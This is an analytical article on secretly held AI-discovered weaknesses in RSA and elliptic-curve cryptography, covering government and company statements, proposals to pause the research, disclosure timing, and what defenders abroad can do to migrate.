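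Britain confirmed the discovery on 3 December. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that it was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). He would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse said that questions about who had made it were "for NSA". The prime minister's office said the danger was neither imminent nor pervasive, according to *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026).

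Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI identified themselves in a joint statement. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the American government. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies consulted closely with the government on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also moved up the migration of their own systems, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

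There is little reason to doubt that the weaknesses exist, because two competing companies reported finding some, a foreign government called the discovery valid, and the companies are taking on a large engineering job to protect themselves. But the joint statement does not say that both companies found the same weakness. Whitehouse did not say whether British mathematicians had checked the result or were relying on the NSA's assessment.

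Outsiders have much less evidence about how serious the weaknesses are. The assurance that there is no immediate threat depends on the resources an attack would require and how soon others could find it, and only the people briefed can judge either. Some private companies have been briefed. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said his firm was among them and that people should assume RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

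*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, by the security researcher Soghoian (2026), collects others' attempts to work out the answer. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms that the NSA's guidance flagged that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on common 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use that word in their own way. Neither claim is confirmed, but they show that it's hard to give useful advice about a secret weakness without also giving clues to attackers, who can read the same guidance.

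Soghoian's main complaint is that the more informative statement came from the NSA rather than NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards. NIST's statement named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings. Many cryptographers distrust the NSA because it is America's code-breaking agency as well as an adviser on defence. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and accepts that only people with access to classified information can say. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers, let them talk about what they learn, and make its own statements through NIST.

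Giving outside reviewers access to the models would have been a poor substitute for sharing the findings. A tester such as UK AISI could ask an unreleased model, with its safeguards off, to search for the same weakness. If the model found it, one more organisation would know about a weakness that was meant to stay secret. Nobody could conclude much from a failed search.

### Whether to pause the research

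*The New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A Reuters report three days later, carried in The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, added that Google had paused too. One of its anonymous sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The NSA was also considering rules that would require American security clearances for sensitive work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit what commercial users of AI could discover. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

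The NSA has since disputed the reports and says it isn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026). The companies' joint statement mentions restricted access to the findings and new safeguards against using their models to develop attacks, but no pause.

A small team makes sense if the aim is to keep a secret, as the lattice papers showed. Many cryptographers were briefed before Anthropic published them. One of them, Charles Hoskinson, posted a hash of the main paper's title before publication so that he could later prove he had known it. Aaronson describes how Michael DeBono then recovered the title by having AI models guess wordings until one matched the hash. That leak was harmless, but a similar leak about a weakness in an algorithm still in use could show attackers which algorithm to target. A pause also prevents new secrets from accumulating while organisations are still replacing the algorithms already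 known to be weak.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues against slowing cryptography research. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products. She still supports careful disclosure and closer work with security agencies when defenders need time to respond. But she argues that cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and that nobody can count on a mathematical discovery staying inside one country or a few companies, so slowing legitimate research leaves adversaries free to make the same discoveries.

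The joint statement supports her last point and cites her for it. If two American companies could each find such weaknesses within months, a third developer elsewhere probably can too. Open-weight models usually trail the frontier by four to seven months. Nobody has shown that this lag holds in mathematics, but if it does, and the discoveries date from October, comparable open models would arrive between February and May 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI might not have finished moving their own systems by then.

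OpenAI's position is less clear than the joint statement suggests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how such work is done and "who sees what when".

A short pause on developing attacks while the most exposed systems migrate would be easier to justify than the proposed clearances. The clearances would probably shut out most foreign researchers, as the June export directive on Anthropic's models did. CIRG drew on several foreign researchers for its review of the lattice papers. Reuters notes that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science, and that American controls on encryption software in the 1990s failed.

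### Disclosure without a deadline

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual practice for software flaws, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes it later, often after 90 days. The deadline stops the maker from ignoring the problem, and publication lets others check the finding and see whether they were affected.

Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a scheme that had passed two rounds of expert review, followed this pattern. According to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (2026), Anthropic shared the attack with the scheme's designers in June and coordinated the public release in July. The designers had weeks to check the mathematics and withdrew HAWK 17 hours after publication. This was an easy case because HAWK was only a candidate for a standard and no deployed system needed a patch.

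The weaknesses in current cryptography don't fit the pattern well. No single maker can fix RSA or an elliptic curve, because banks, phones, websites and government networks all have their own copies. If the 90 days had started with the American announcement on 2 December, they would end on 2 March 2027, probably before even Anthropic and OpenAI had finished migrating. Publishing a working method then could expose organisations that had done nothing wrong.

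The companies and the American government have not announced a publication date. Without one, outsiders don't know when they will be able to check the claims, and the agencies face no deadline for explaining themselves. It would be better for the government to release the details in stages. It could first name the affected algorithms, then say roughly what resources the attack requires, and publish the method once the most important systems have switched to other algorithms. Naming an algorithm would help attackers somewhat, though they already have candidates from rumours.

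The company could also prove that an attack works without revealing how, by breaking test keys that independent cryptographers generate. This would still reveal which algorithm is weak. The test is useless if the attack takes too much computation to run, which the official assurances do not rule out.

### What defenders in other countries could do

A bank in Warsaw could act on the lattice papers without anyone's permission. Its own experts could read the proofs, or it could rely on CIRG, whose members could share their reasoning openly. It could conclude that ML-KEM was still a good choice and pick a higher security level.

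The other weaknesses left it with far fewer options.

| What the bank needs to do | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the finding | Check the proofs | Trust the companies and governments |
| Find affected systems | Search for the named lattice schemes | Guess from official guidance and rumours |
| Judge the urgency | Use CIRG's cost estimate | Trust that there is no immediate threat |
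| Protect new messages | Use stronger settings and combine schemes | Replace RSA and elliptic curves everywhere |

Keeping a weakness secret does less damage here than with an ordinary software flaw, because the remedy, a move to post-quantum cryptography, is the same whichever older method is weak. Kovacs (2026), in *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reported that British and Australian agencies joined the call for this move. Google and Mozilla also sped up their own transitions, which will help users of their software in every country if the websites they visit also support the new algorithms.

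But no large organisation can replace everything at once. A defender who knew that only one type of elliptic curve was weak could replace that type first, or switch temporarily to a larger curve if that would help. Soghoian fears that organisations without such details will rush and take down important systems. The announcements have already caused confusion. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that even security experts struggled to tell how severe the threat was.

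Cryptographers often plan with a rule from the mathematician Michele Mosca. If data must stay secret for x years, migration takes y years and a practical attack is z years away, then some of the data is at risk when

x + y > z

A hospital that must keep records private for 20 years and needs five years to migrate is safe only if the attack is at least 25 years away. The hospital can estimate the first two periods, but the new findings may have changed how far away the attack is, and the people who know by how much can't tell it. Britain's government had a classified briefing, but a country without a similar relationship with Washington may know no more than the hospital does.

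Even British organisations received conflicting signals about how quickly to act. The NCSC advised urgent action in response to the American warning, but pointed them to its own timelines. Those published in 2025 give organisations until 2035 to finish, eight years after Anthropic and OpenAI expect to. A British hospital can't tell whether the companies are moving faster because of what they know or because they have more engineers.
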